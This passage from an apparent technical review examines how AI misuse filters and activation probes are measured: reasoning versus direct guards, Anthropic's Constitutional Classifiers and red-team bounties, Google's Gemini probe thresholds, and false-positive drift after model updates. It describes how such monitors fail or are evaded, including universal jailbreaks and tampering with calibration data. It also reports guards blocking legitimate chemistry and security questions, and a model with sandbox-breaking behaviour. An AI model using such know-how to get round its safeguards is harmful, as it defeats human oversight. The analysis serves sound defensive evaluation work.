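On three of the nine sets, stated confidence caught no harmful texts in either mode. The two scores mostly ranked the texts alike, with rank correlations above 0.8 on average, so the problem is probably that the stated numbers are too coarse. A model that uses only a few values, such as 90 and 95, gives many texts the same score. If the group with the highest score contains more than 1% of the harmless texts, any threshold that flags texts at all will exceed a 1% false positive rate.

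The paper's conclusion that token probabilities are much better than stated confidence holds mainly in the direct mode. With reasoning on, the averages differ by little more than a point, and on the OpenAI Moderation set stated confidence catches 29.0%, against 6.7% for token probabilities. Reasoning appears to degrade the token score until it is little better than the stated one.

### Combining the modes

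The simplest remedy in the study is to average the scores from the two modes. On CovidQA, this raises QwQ-32B's detection at 1% to 79.2%, better than either mode alone. On the safety sets, averaging gives Qwen2.5-32B its highest accuracy, 82.2%, but its detection at 1% is 33.0%, compared with 24.1% for reasoning and 36.1% for the direct mode. An operator who cares only about strict thresholds would do better to leave reasoning off for that model.

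Instructing QwQ-32B to answer "Unsafe" only if at least 90% certain also helped. With reasoning, its detection rate on ToxicChat at a 1% false positive rate rose from 21.5% to 40.1%. Answering directly, without reasoning, still did better overall.

Averaging also requires reasoning about every case, which is slow. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, timed a reasoning guard at about 10 seconds per verdict and a guard that answered directly at 0.07 seconds. A system uses less compute if it reasons only about cases that a quick first check has flagged, as Claude Code's automatic permission check does.

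### Small test sets and wrong labels

Some of the test sets are small. The published rates are consistent with 329 harmless replies in HarmBench, 368 in XSTest and 127 harmless prompts in AegisSafetyTest. A 1% limit on false alarms allows three in each of the first two sets and one in the third, so the detection figures for these sets are rough.

ToxicChat gives firmer evidence because it has about 2,490 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-alarm rate allows 24 false alarms. At that rate, the safety-trained model catches 27% of harmful prompts with reasoning and 63% without. That model also does better without reasoning on all nine sets, which would be unlikely if small samples were the cause.

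Wrong labels are a more serious worry because they can limit the measured performance of even a perfect guard. If 2% of the texts labelled harmless are really harmful, a perfect guard would score them as high as the other harmful texts. At an apparent 1% false-positive rate, it could then catch only half of the correctly labelled harmful texts, though its AUROC would still be 0.99. This could bias the comparison against reasoning if reasoning makes a guard more confident about harmful texts mislabelled as harmless.

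*Reasoning's Razor* includes no test of this. Na deliberately corrupted labels, but only in the training data, which affects what a guard learns and does not change the test labels. Newer benchmarks may also have the problem. For example, *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes most of its labels from a majority vote of three language models.

Bad labels are unlikely to explain the XSTest result, though. At a 5% false-positive rate, which allows 18 false alarms, the model catches only 2 of the 78 harmful replies when it reasons. In direct mode, it catches 61 with three false alarms. Bad labels could be the cause only if at least 16 of the "harmless" replies were harmful in a way that reasoning detects and direct mode misses.

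### Larger and newer models

Model size has no clear effect in the study. On the safety sets, the direct mode's lead at 1% is 12 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 2 for the 14-billion one and 12 for the 32-billion one. For Lynx, the lead shrinks from 11 points at 8 billion parameters to 3 at 70 billion, which might mean that reasoning hurts larger hallucination detectors less. However, one of the six test sets shows the same detection rates for both Lynx models, probably because of a copying error, so the 3-point figure is approximate. All the models are open, date from 2025 or earlier, and are far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

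Na's two papers support the finding about strict thresholds. In the first, a reasoning guard catches 10.1% of harmful cases at a 1% false-positive rate, while a small classifier that gives only a label catches 44.8%. The two models also differ in architecture, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone. In the second, a reasoning guard for images and text gives 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1 and keeps only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Because the papers share an author and test guards from one family, they are weaker evidence than two independent replications would be.

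Results from the same work are evidence against the claim that reasoning improves accuracy. Na trained two copies of a 1.2-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data, one to reason before its verdict and the other to give the verdict alone. The reasoning copy had an average F1 score of 81.35, and the other had 81.42. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, calculated here from each guard's own verdicts.) This is a fairer comparison than switching reasoning off in a model trained with it, and it agrees with the OpenAI Moderation example, where the accuracy gain disappeared once both thresholds moved. Reasoning does sometimes help, as in Na's second paper, where the reasoning guard has the better F1 on user prompts, 78.7 against 75.9, mainly because of prompts that consist of images.

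*AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer guard, built on Google's Gemma 4, that can reason about every policy it checks, about none, or only about those it identifies as difficult. Its average F1 in these modes is 89.7, 89.3 and 90.3 respectively. Such similar scores don't rule out a large gap at a strict threshold, since the safety-trained Llama's modes differed by less than 4 points in accuracy but by 26 points in detection at 1%.

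Kazemi Rad and colleagues also ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a 20-billion-parameter guard, at its low, medium and high reasoning settings, where its average F1 was 90.5, 90.0 and 82.0 respectively. At the high setting, longer reasoning may have made the guard worse at telling harmful texts from harmless ones, or it may only have made the guard stricter or more lenient. In the second case an operator could recover the loss by moving the threshold, but F1 at a single operating point doesn't show which explanation is right.

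## Misuse filters in production at Anthropic and Google

A company that runs a guard on live traffic can usually measure only one operating point directly. The guard blocks requests at one threshold, so users and hired attackers encounter it only at that setting. Live traffic is also unlabeled, so the company can count the blocked requests but not how many of them were harmful.

### Constitutional Classifiers

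*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense that Anthropic built against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the model's reply as it appears and can stop it partway. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

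The main test used a constitution about chemical weapons. The guarded model refused 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of the training data, compared with 14% for the same model without the guard. In a sample of 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai, the guard raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Running the guard increased computation by 23.7%.

The rise in refusals amounts to 19 conversations, so the estimate is imprecise. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) notes that the rise was not statistically significant.

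Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers before publishing this operating point. They chose the combination that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives. Two of the limits used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations: at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer conversations and at most 5% on single questions. The third allowed at most 5 percentage points of extra refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

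An earlier prototype had refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. When the researchers applied their improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, which also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refusals fell to about 1.74%. The new version also let through fewer of the attacks that people had tried on the prototype. Readers can rank two systems without a full curve when one has both fewer misses and fewer false positives. However, those attacks were aimed at the prototype, so the comparison of misses favours the new version.

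### One threshold, several false-positive rates

The guard blocked very different shares of harmless material depending on where the material came from:

| Harmless material | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions | 1.50% |
| Chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions | 26.05% |

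(The Claude.ai and WildChat figures count only refusals that the guard added to the model's own.)

A chemist who asks graduate-level questions could therefore find about one in four blocked by a guard with a headline figure of 0.38%. Such questions are too rare to affect that figure much. If one conversation in 1,000 involved GPQA-style questions, blocking 26% of them would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the overall rate.

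A full ROC curve drawn from ordinary traffic would also hide this problem, because its false-positive rate averages over the same mix of users. To see it, a reader needs each user group's false-positive rate at the chosen threshold, or a separate curve for each group. Sharma and colleagues think the classifier doesn't understand the harder questions well enough. They support this with their finding that larger classifiers generally blocked fewer harmless chemistry questions at the same detection rate.

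### The cascade in Constitutional Classifiers++

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the guard in three steps. They first replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt. The new classifier was harder to get past but used 50% more computation than the pair.

They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, an arrangement called a cascade. The smaller classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the larger classifier. Escalating an exchange doesn't refuse it, so the smaller classifier can have a very low threshold, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. It still accounted for about 77% of the system's compute because it ran on every exchange.

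In the final system, a linear activation probe does the cheap screening, using internal states that the guarded model computes anyway. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well. The final score is a weighted sum of the two systems' raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

A cascade has two thresholds, so its operating points form a surface rather than a curve. The probe's threshold also limits the system's detection rate. If the probe escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and the second stage catches 95% of those, the system catches 93%. Lowering the second threshold can raise this to 98% at most.

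Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, where a guard scores real requests without its decisions reaching users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of traffic, which it would have refused in a live deployment.

The paper compares four systems:

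| System | Compute, relative to the last generation | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is the cost of the new guard as a share of the old guard's. The extra cost of running a guarded model is a separate figure, which Anthropic puts at roughly 1% in its own summary of the work, calculated for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

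That summary also describes 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", whereas the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The difference has little effect on the false-positive rate, which can't be much above 0.05% if harmful queries are rare. It matters a great deal for precision, because the published figures don't show whether 10 or 490 of the 500 refusals per million exchanges were correct.

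Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% came from a guard with a narrower constitution and differently chosen thresholds. The table gives a refusal rate of 0.073% for the researchers' own version of the previous-generation guard, and compared with that rate, the drop is about a third.

The table shows that the two-stage cascade improves on the last generation, because it is better in every column. It doesn't show whether the final system is more robust than the two-stage cascade. The final system has a lower vulnerability rate, but it also refuses about 40% more traffic, and the cascade might do as well if its operator lowered the threshold until it refused 0.050%. The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* highlights the two-stage cascade and its 0.036% refusal rate, while another version of the paper highlights a different operating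 point.

The researchers tried to match the systems' false positives beforehand by setting the last-generation guard and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations each. On production traffic, however, the last-generation guard refused almost twice as much as the exchange classifier. The probe, also set to 0.1% on WildChat, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did. Matching classifiers on one population therefore doesn't guarantee that they will match on another.

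### Why the vulnerability rate isn't a detection rate

Red-teamers, who attacked the system to find its weaknesses for payments of up to $35,000, found one high-risk vulnerability in the final version after about 198,000 queries, a rate of 0.005 per thousand queries. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

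The vulnerability rate is the number of successful strategies divided by the number of queries that red-teamers sent while searching for them. A detection rate counts harmful requests instead. If someone used one successful strategy 10,000 times, the guard would miss 10,000 harmful requests, but the strategy would still count as one vulnerability. The vulnerability rate also falls if red-teamers send more queries that have no chance of working.

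The result also depends heavily on who is searching for attacks. Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack that got the model behind the two-stage cascade to answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. Expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most questions in a domain, but this took substantial effort and automated tools.

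A rate estimated from one vulnerability is also very uncertain. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. At the two-stage cascade's rate, that chance would be about 48%. These figures treat queries as independent, which understates the uncertainty because red-teamers build on their earlier attempts. The final system may well be the most robust of the four, but a single vulnerability is weak evidence that it is more robust than the two-stage cascade.

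To draw an ROC curve, the researchers would need a fixed set of harmful exchanges, a set of harmless ones, and the guard's score for each. They already have most of this. Their offline tests use about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming. With thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the best probe let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. They also plot a curve from these data, but it shows attack success against the amount of computation used, at a fixed refusal rate.

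Such an offline curve would still describe only past attacks. People change their approach when a guard blocks them, so a recorded attack can't show what the attacker would have tried next. The 2025 guard blocked 95% of a fixed set of jailbreak attempts, yet when Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week, one of 339 participants found a universal jailbreak. Measuring detection against people who adapt would require a new red-teaming campaign at every threshold, and the campaign against the final system took an estimated 1,736 hours. This is a good reason to publish only one red-teamed point, although the offline curve would take very little work to add.

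### Google's weighted threshold

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which Google DeepMind published in January 2026, states exactly how its researchers chose an operating point. The probes check prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks. For each candidate threshold τ, the researchers compute the error rate *e* on every validation set, multiply it by a weight *w*, and take the threshold with the lowest weighted average:

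$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau} \frac{\sum_i w_i\, e_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Missed attacks have a weight of 5, and false alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50. False alarms on hard harmless cases, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened, have a weight of 2. The researchers want almost no ordinary users to trigger the filter, but they accept some false alarms among people who ask about security.

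Suppose a probe has three possible thresholds with these error rates:

| Threshold | Ordinary traffic flagged | Hard harmless cases flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.8% | 12% | 8% |
| Middle | 0.3% | 7% | 14% |
| High | 0.1% | 3% | 25% |

With Google's weights, the low threshold scores 50 × 0.8 + 2 × 12 + 5 × 8 = 104, the middle one scores 99 and the high one scores 136. The middle threshold has the lowest, and so best, score. Dividing by the total weight doesn't change the order. If the weight on misses falls from 5 to 1, the scores become 72, 43 and 36, and the high threshold is best. If that weight rises to 20, the scores become 224, 309 and 511, and the low threshold is best.

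The false-alarm rate has ten times the weight of the miss rate, but these weights apply to rates, not to individual mistakes. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a single miss counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms on ordinary traffic.

The researchers had in fact started with a weight of 1 on misses. They changed it to 5 because the original weighting led to extremely high miss rates, and an appendix gives the earlier results. For the probe that they selected for further experiments, the two weightings compare as follows:

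| | Weight 5 on misses | Weight 1 on misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Hard harmless short prompts flagged | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.03% | 9.96% |
| Automated red-teaming attacks missed | 42.46% | 69.61% |

The change roughly halves the misses on short attacks and more than triples the false alarms on ordinary prompts. The weighting also determines which of 100 training runs the researchers keep, so the two columns may describe different copies of the probe, and not all of the difference is movement along one trade-off curve.

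The weighting also changes how the classifiers rank. With a weight of 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest overall test error when simply prompted to judge each request, and the selected probe ranks sixth. With a weight of 1, the selected probe ranks second and Flash eighth. Flash's error rates are the same in both rankings, because it gives a plain verdict with no threshold to adjust. Its rank falls because its false alarms count for more and the probes have moved to stricter thresholds.

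Under the first weighting, the selected probe and Flash happen to miss the same share of short attacks, 8.58%, so their false positive rates can be compared directly. Flash flags 0.3% of ordinary short prompts, compared with 0.7% for the probe, but it flags 14.09% of the hard harmless ones, compared with 6.71% for the probe. Most users would be better off with Flash and security professionals with the probe, which a single weighted score can't show.

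### A threshold sweep on two sets of harmful prompts

The choice of harmful cases matters in the same way. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for any yes-or-no judgement a developer specifies. They used it to filter prompts for a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a standard set for testing attacks on language models, and from the unsafe half of XSTest, whose prompts closely resemble its safe ones. They varied the threshold, and two of the settings show the pattern:

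| Jev threshold | AdvBench prompts answered | Unsafe XSTest prompts answered | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 349 of 520 | 178 of 200 | 3 of 250 |
| 0.50 | 2 of 520 | 15 of 200 | 27 of 250 |
| 0.765 | 4 of 520 | 29 of 200 | 10 of 250 |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.765 lets through 17 more safe prompts. It also lets through two more harmful prompts from AdvBench and 14 more from XSTest, even though the XSTest set is less than half the size. A developer who tested only on AdvBench would therefore think the change had almost no downside. The average Jev score is 0.98 for AdvBench and 0.87 for the unsafe XSTest prompts, so many more of the XSTest prompts score close to the thresholds an operator might consider.

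The sweep also allows a fairer comparison with Cognetti and Krishnamachari's tiered filter, which lets the model answer prompts with middling scores and then has Jev check the answer. At its initial settings, the tiered filter refused 4.0% of safe prompts and answered 18.5% of unsafe XSTest prompts. The simple filter at 0.765 does better, answering only 14.5% of the unsafe prompts at the same refusal rate. A comparison with the simple filter only at 0.50 would miss this, and the tiered filter would seem to make a reasonable trade of safety for fewer refusals. After tuning, the tiered filter answered 12.5% of unsafe prompts, still refusing 4.0% of safe ones, but this small gain did not appear in a test on held-out prompts.

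Both designs exceeded their target for false positives in that test. The researchers chose thresholds that refused at most 10% of safe prompts in one part of the data, but the same thresholds refused 14% in the rest. Chance could explain the gap, because the held-out data had only about 100 safe prompts. The counts of answered prompts also measure harm only approximately. In a manual check of 40 answers given to harmful prompts without the filter, six were safe.

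### Filters in Anthropic's system cards

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety tests. The executive summaries of Anthropic's September 2026 cards describe a deliberate choice of operating point. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released with two levels of safeguards, with the stricter level applied to Fable. Because the model is better at cyberattacks than its predecessors, Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin" for Fable and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless work. Fable 5.1's safeguards give fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5.

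Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a similar margin as temporary while the company works on the false-positive rate. From these statements, a security researcher can learn which way Anthropic moved the operating point and why, but not how many harmless requests to expect the filter to block.

The next release came with figures, but only relative ones. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If those two categories cover all the blocks, cybersecurity accounted for about three quarters of the blocks with Fable 5.1, so the overall figure mostly reflects the change for cybersecurity users.

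A higher threshold would also reduce blocks, but Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, the classifiers have become better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. To check this, an outsider would need to compare the two versions on the same attacks.

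## A fixed threshold after the underlying model is updated

A threshold is a number on one model's scale of scores, and that scale can change when a developer updates the model. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, scores text and images for harmful content. In its guide to the service, OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so customers who base their own policies on the scores may need to recalibrate those policies.

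Activation probes are especially vulnerable to model updates because they read the internal states of one particular model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied an operator who sets a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then keeps the probe and threshold unchanged when someone else replaces the underlying language model. They don't claim that any particular company is in this position, and they tested only open models with up to 9 billion parameters. A threshold can also miss its target when the model stays the same but the tasks change.

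### Eighteen tests of a frozen threshold

Shire and Kim studied 16 updates, each pairing an older and a newer version of a public model. They tested two of the updates on two collections of labelled prompts and the other 14 on one, which makes 18 combinations of update and collection, or cells. The first phase has nine cells from seven updates, and the second has nine cells from nine updates.

In each cell, a linear probe was trained on the older model five times, each time on a different 3,200 of the same 4,000 prompts. The threshold was set on separate harmless prompts, 1,000 in the first phase and 5,000 in the second. The test prompts were then run through both models with the probe and threshold unchanged.

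With 1,000 harmless prompts, a threshold that flags 1% of them sits near the tenth-highest score, so it depends heavily on which prompts are in the set. To average out this variation, the harmless prompts were divided 1,000 times into a part for setting the threshold and a part for testing it.

They count a threshold as over-blocking if the update at least doubles its false-positive rate, and as under-blocking if the rate falls to half or less. In the first phase, the threshold over-blocked in 8 of 9 cells. In the second, it over-blocked in 2 of 9 and under-blocked in one. AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18. Five of the cells show the range:

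| Update | FPR after, as a multiple of FPR before | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last training step | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

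(A base model only continues text, and an instruct model has had further training to follow instructions.)

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table's multiple is higher than the ratio of these rates because it averages the ratios from the separate partitions.) If 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, the old model gives about 40 hits and 100 false alarms, and the new one gives 79 hits and about 1,500 false alarms. The effect is worse on borderline material such as XSTest's safe prompts, where a probe at a slightly deeper layer of the same model went from flagging 5% to flagging 48%.

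The detection rate rose in all ten over-blocking cells, so an operator who monitored only that rate would think the update had helped. In the last row of the table, the update nearly eliminated false alarms, so users would have had less to complain about, but it also halved the detection rate.

The counts from the two phases don't show that one kind of update is more damaging than another. Six of the seven updates in the first phase turn a base model into an instruct model, whereas most of those in the second start from a model that already follows instructions. Shire and Kim also prepared the probe's input differently. In the first phase, they gave both models the bare text of the prompt. In the second, they put the prompt into each instruct model's chat format and averaged the internal states over the user's words only. The mix of prompts differs too, and they used a rule written in advance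 to select the updates only in the second phase.

How the probe reads the prompt may matter a good deal. When Shire and Kim used the internal state at the end of the chat-formatted prompt instead of the average, none of the second-phase thresholds over-blocked and three under-blocked. They also reselected the layers, so the reading position may not be the only cause. Also, three of the eight over-blocking cells in the first phase were borderline, with false-positive rates 2.1 to 2.4 times as high as before.

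### A shift that AUROC can't show

An example with normally distributed scores shows how the false-positive rate can rise so much while AUROC stays the same. Suppose that on the old model, the scores of harmless prompts have a mean of 0 and those of harmful prompts have a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts and 37% of the harmful ones.

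Now suppose the update adds 1.3 to every score. Any prompt that scored at least 1.03 on the old model reaches 2.33 on the new one. That applies to about 15% of harmless prompts and 83% of harmful ones. In general, if the update adds δ to every score, the false-positive rate at a threshold *T* becomes

$$F(\delta) = 1 - \Phi(T-\delta),$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x.

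The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one also follows a normal curve, with a standard deviation of √2. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(2+\delta)-(0+\delta)}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.92.$$

The shift cancels, so the update doesn't change AUROC. These invented figures are close to the Mistral results in the first row of the table, where AUROC stays near 0.91 and detection rises from 40% to 79%.

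A downward shift of 0.95 in every score reduces the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.05%. If the probe had been catching 74% of harmful prompts, it would now catch 38%. That drop is close to the one measured in the under-blocking cell.

In the cases discussed earlier, the full curve showed what a single operating point left out. Here, the failure is visible at the operating point but not in the area under the curve. Plotting both ROC curves in full would show it only if the frozen threshold were marked on each.

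Strict thresholds are sensitive to small shifts because few harmless scores lie beyond them and many lie just below. A shift of 0.3 more than doubles a 1% false-positive rate, to 2.1%, but raises a 5% rate only to 8.9%. Shire and Kim's results follow this pattern. With a 5% target, the threshold over-blocked in 5 of the 18 cells instead of 10. The shift still adds more false alarms at the looser threshold (3.9 percentage points, compared with 1.1), so the smaller relative increase doesn't make that threshold safer.

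### Changes in spread

An update can also spread the scores out. If the standard deviation of the harmless scores grows from 1 to 1.3 and their mean stays at 0, a threshold of 2.33 is only 1.79 standard deviations above the mean, and 3.7% of harmless prompts exceed it. If the update stretches the harmful scores by the same factor, the prompts stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change.

Shire and Kim's two-moment model allows for both effects. (The moments are the mean and the standard deviation.) It takes each harmless prompt's score x on the old model and estimates its score on the new one as

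$$\tilde{x} = \mu_1 + (x-\mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0},$$

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it. The share of these estimates at or above the frozen threshold is the modelled false-positive rate. The model slides and stretches the real scores, so it doesn't need them to follow a normal curve.

They tested it in the second phase on 63 combinations of update and layer, after recording their predictions in their own private repository before any scores existed. The modelled change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 57 of the 63. That overstates how well the model works, because the rate hardly moved in 41 combinations. Among the 22 where it did move, the model came within the same factor in 17, and a version that allowed only a shift did so in 9. The gap was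 larger in the first phase, where the full model fitted 103 of the 120 combinations in which the rate moved and the shift alone fitted 32. The change in spread therefore explains much of the change in the rate. The model can't forecast damage, though, because it needs the new scores of the same prompts whose false-positive rate it estimates.

An experiment by Shire and Kim gives a clue to why an update moves the scores. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on either general instructions or safety examples. After only 25 training steps, the false-positive rate missed its target by a factor of about 1.6 on average across layers with the general data, and about 10 with the safety data. Training for longer did not increase the error. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the harmful side of the probe. This is plausible, but they call it an interpretation, and they ran each kind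 of training only once, on one model.

### Checks that notice the damage

Some operators might use AUROC to decide whether a probe still works after an update. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) counts a fall of 0.05 or more as a large drop and an AUROC below 0.70 as an operational failure. These criteria catch some damage. In Duan's tests on two open models, fine-tuning caused a large drop in 43% to 54% of cases, while storing the model's weights at lower precision rarely did. But all 18 of Shire and Kim's cells pass under both criteria.

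Duan also measured detection at a 1% false-positive rate, and detection often fell much more than AUROC. For probes that detect high-stakes conversations, the median fall was 12 percentage points in detection and 0.014 in AUROC. Detection at 1% shows damage at low false-positive rates better than AUROC does, but it can't show whether a fixed threshold has drifted, because the threshold is reset after the update to give 1%.

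Shire and Kim propose estimating the false-positive rate directly. The operator keeps the harmless prompts used to set the threshold and runs them through the updated model. The estimated-rate check fits normal curves to the mean and standard deviation of the prompts' scores before and after the update, then estimates what fraction of scores exceed the frozen threshold in each case. It raises an alarm if the estimated rate has at least doubled or halved.

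They compared this with an AUROC check based on Duan's criteria in 156 first-phase cells, this time counting each tested layer as a cell of its own. On average, about 103 of these layer cells were damaged, meaning that their false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved. The comparison also included two other ways to use the stored prompts:

| Check | Damaged layer cells flagged | Undamaged layer cells passed |
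|---|---|---|
| AUROC check | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Estimated rate | 0.918 | 0.898 |
| Direct count above the threshold | 0.936 | 0.886 |
| Test for any change in the scores | 0.966 | 0.543 |

The AUROC check flagged only two layer cells. A more sensitive cut-off probably wouldn't help, because the size of the AUROC drop was only weakly correlated with the damage (0.37, with an uncertainty range that includes zero). In the Gemma update, AUROC rose slightly while the false-positive rate went up almost sevenfold. The last check in the table, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, reacts to any difference between the old and new scores, so it flags almost half of the harmless updates.

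### Re-setting the threshold

If the false-positive rate has moved, the operator can reset the threshold to the score that 1% of the same stored prompts reach on the updated model. This takes one pass of the prompts through the model and no new labels. In the nine first-phase cells, the new threshold returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.98% and 1.02%.

A single operator should expect a less exact result, because these averages cover 1,000 partitions of the data. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for how many harmless examples are needed. To estimate a false-positive rate *p* to within a fraction *r* of its value, with roughly 95% confidence, an operator needs about

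$$n \approx \frac{4}{r^2p}$$

of them. For a 1% rate, 1,000 prompts give a range of roughly 0.4% to 1.6%. Narrowing the range to 0.75% to 1.25% takes 6,400 prompts.

Choosing a new threshold doesn't always restore the old detection rate. On one collection, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the Mistral base-to-instruct update and 35.1% afterward with its new threshold. On the other, detection fell from 71.3% to 62.6%. The update had therefore made the probe somewhat worse at strict thresholds, although AUROC fell by less than 0.006 on both collections. In the other seven cells, detection stayed close to its old level or improved.

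A repair that looks successful by AUROC can leave the threshold wrong. Duan maps the new model's internal states to the old model's, using unlabelled prompts run through both, and reports that this repaired every stale probe in a set of 111. Shire and Kim tried two versions of this repair and kept the old threshold. The false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine first-phase cells with one version and in six of the nine with the other. An operator who uses this repair still has to measure the false-positive rate afterwards.

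For a classifier with many customers, Berlin proposes that the developer use harmless examples to rescale the scores at each release, so that a score of 0.30 always corresponds to a 1% false-positive rate, 0.50 to 0.1%, and so on. Each customer can then keep its own threshold. On a credit-card fraud detector, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate gave a rate of 1.02% on fresh transactions, though Berlin tested only one version of the detector and not a series of updates.

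The repairs that use harmless examples depend on those examples resembling the harmless traffic the guard will see. The operator also has to protect the stored examples from tampering, because changing even a small part of the set can make the guard miss almost all harmful prompts.

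## Models that decline to answer

A test that counts only right answers gives a model no reason to decline a question, because a guess is sometimes right and "I don't know" never is. OpenAI's 2025 post *Why Language Models Hallucinate* illustrates this with two of the company's own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
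| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Its coverage is 99% and its selective risk is 76% (75/99), compared with 48% and 54% (26/48) for the other model.

These points lie at very different coverages, so they don't settle which model would do better if both answered equally often. Suppose, though, that o4-mini had a confidence score and answered only the 48% of questions with the highest scores. It answered 24% of all the questions correctly, so its risk couldn't fall below 50%. To match gpt-5-thinking-mini's risk of 54%, it would have to discard 49 wrong answers for every two right ones. Only a nearly perfect confidence score could do that, so gpt-5-thinking-mini is very probably the better model at that coverage.

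### The price of a wrong answer

The paper behind OpenAI's post proposes stating a confidence target *t* in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns one point, declining earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can then expect to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 80% sure expects to gain 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 70% sure expects to lose 0.2. A target of zero makes wrong answers free, which is how ordinary accuracy treats them.

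Chow's rule for character readers has the same form, and the costs determine its threshold. If a right answer earns *a*, declining earns *b* and a wrong answer earns *w*, then answering pays when

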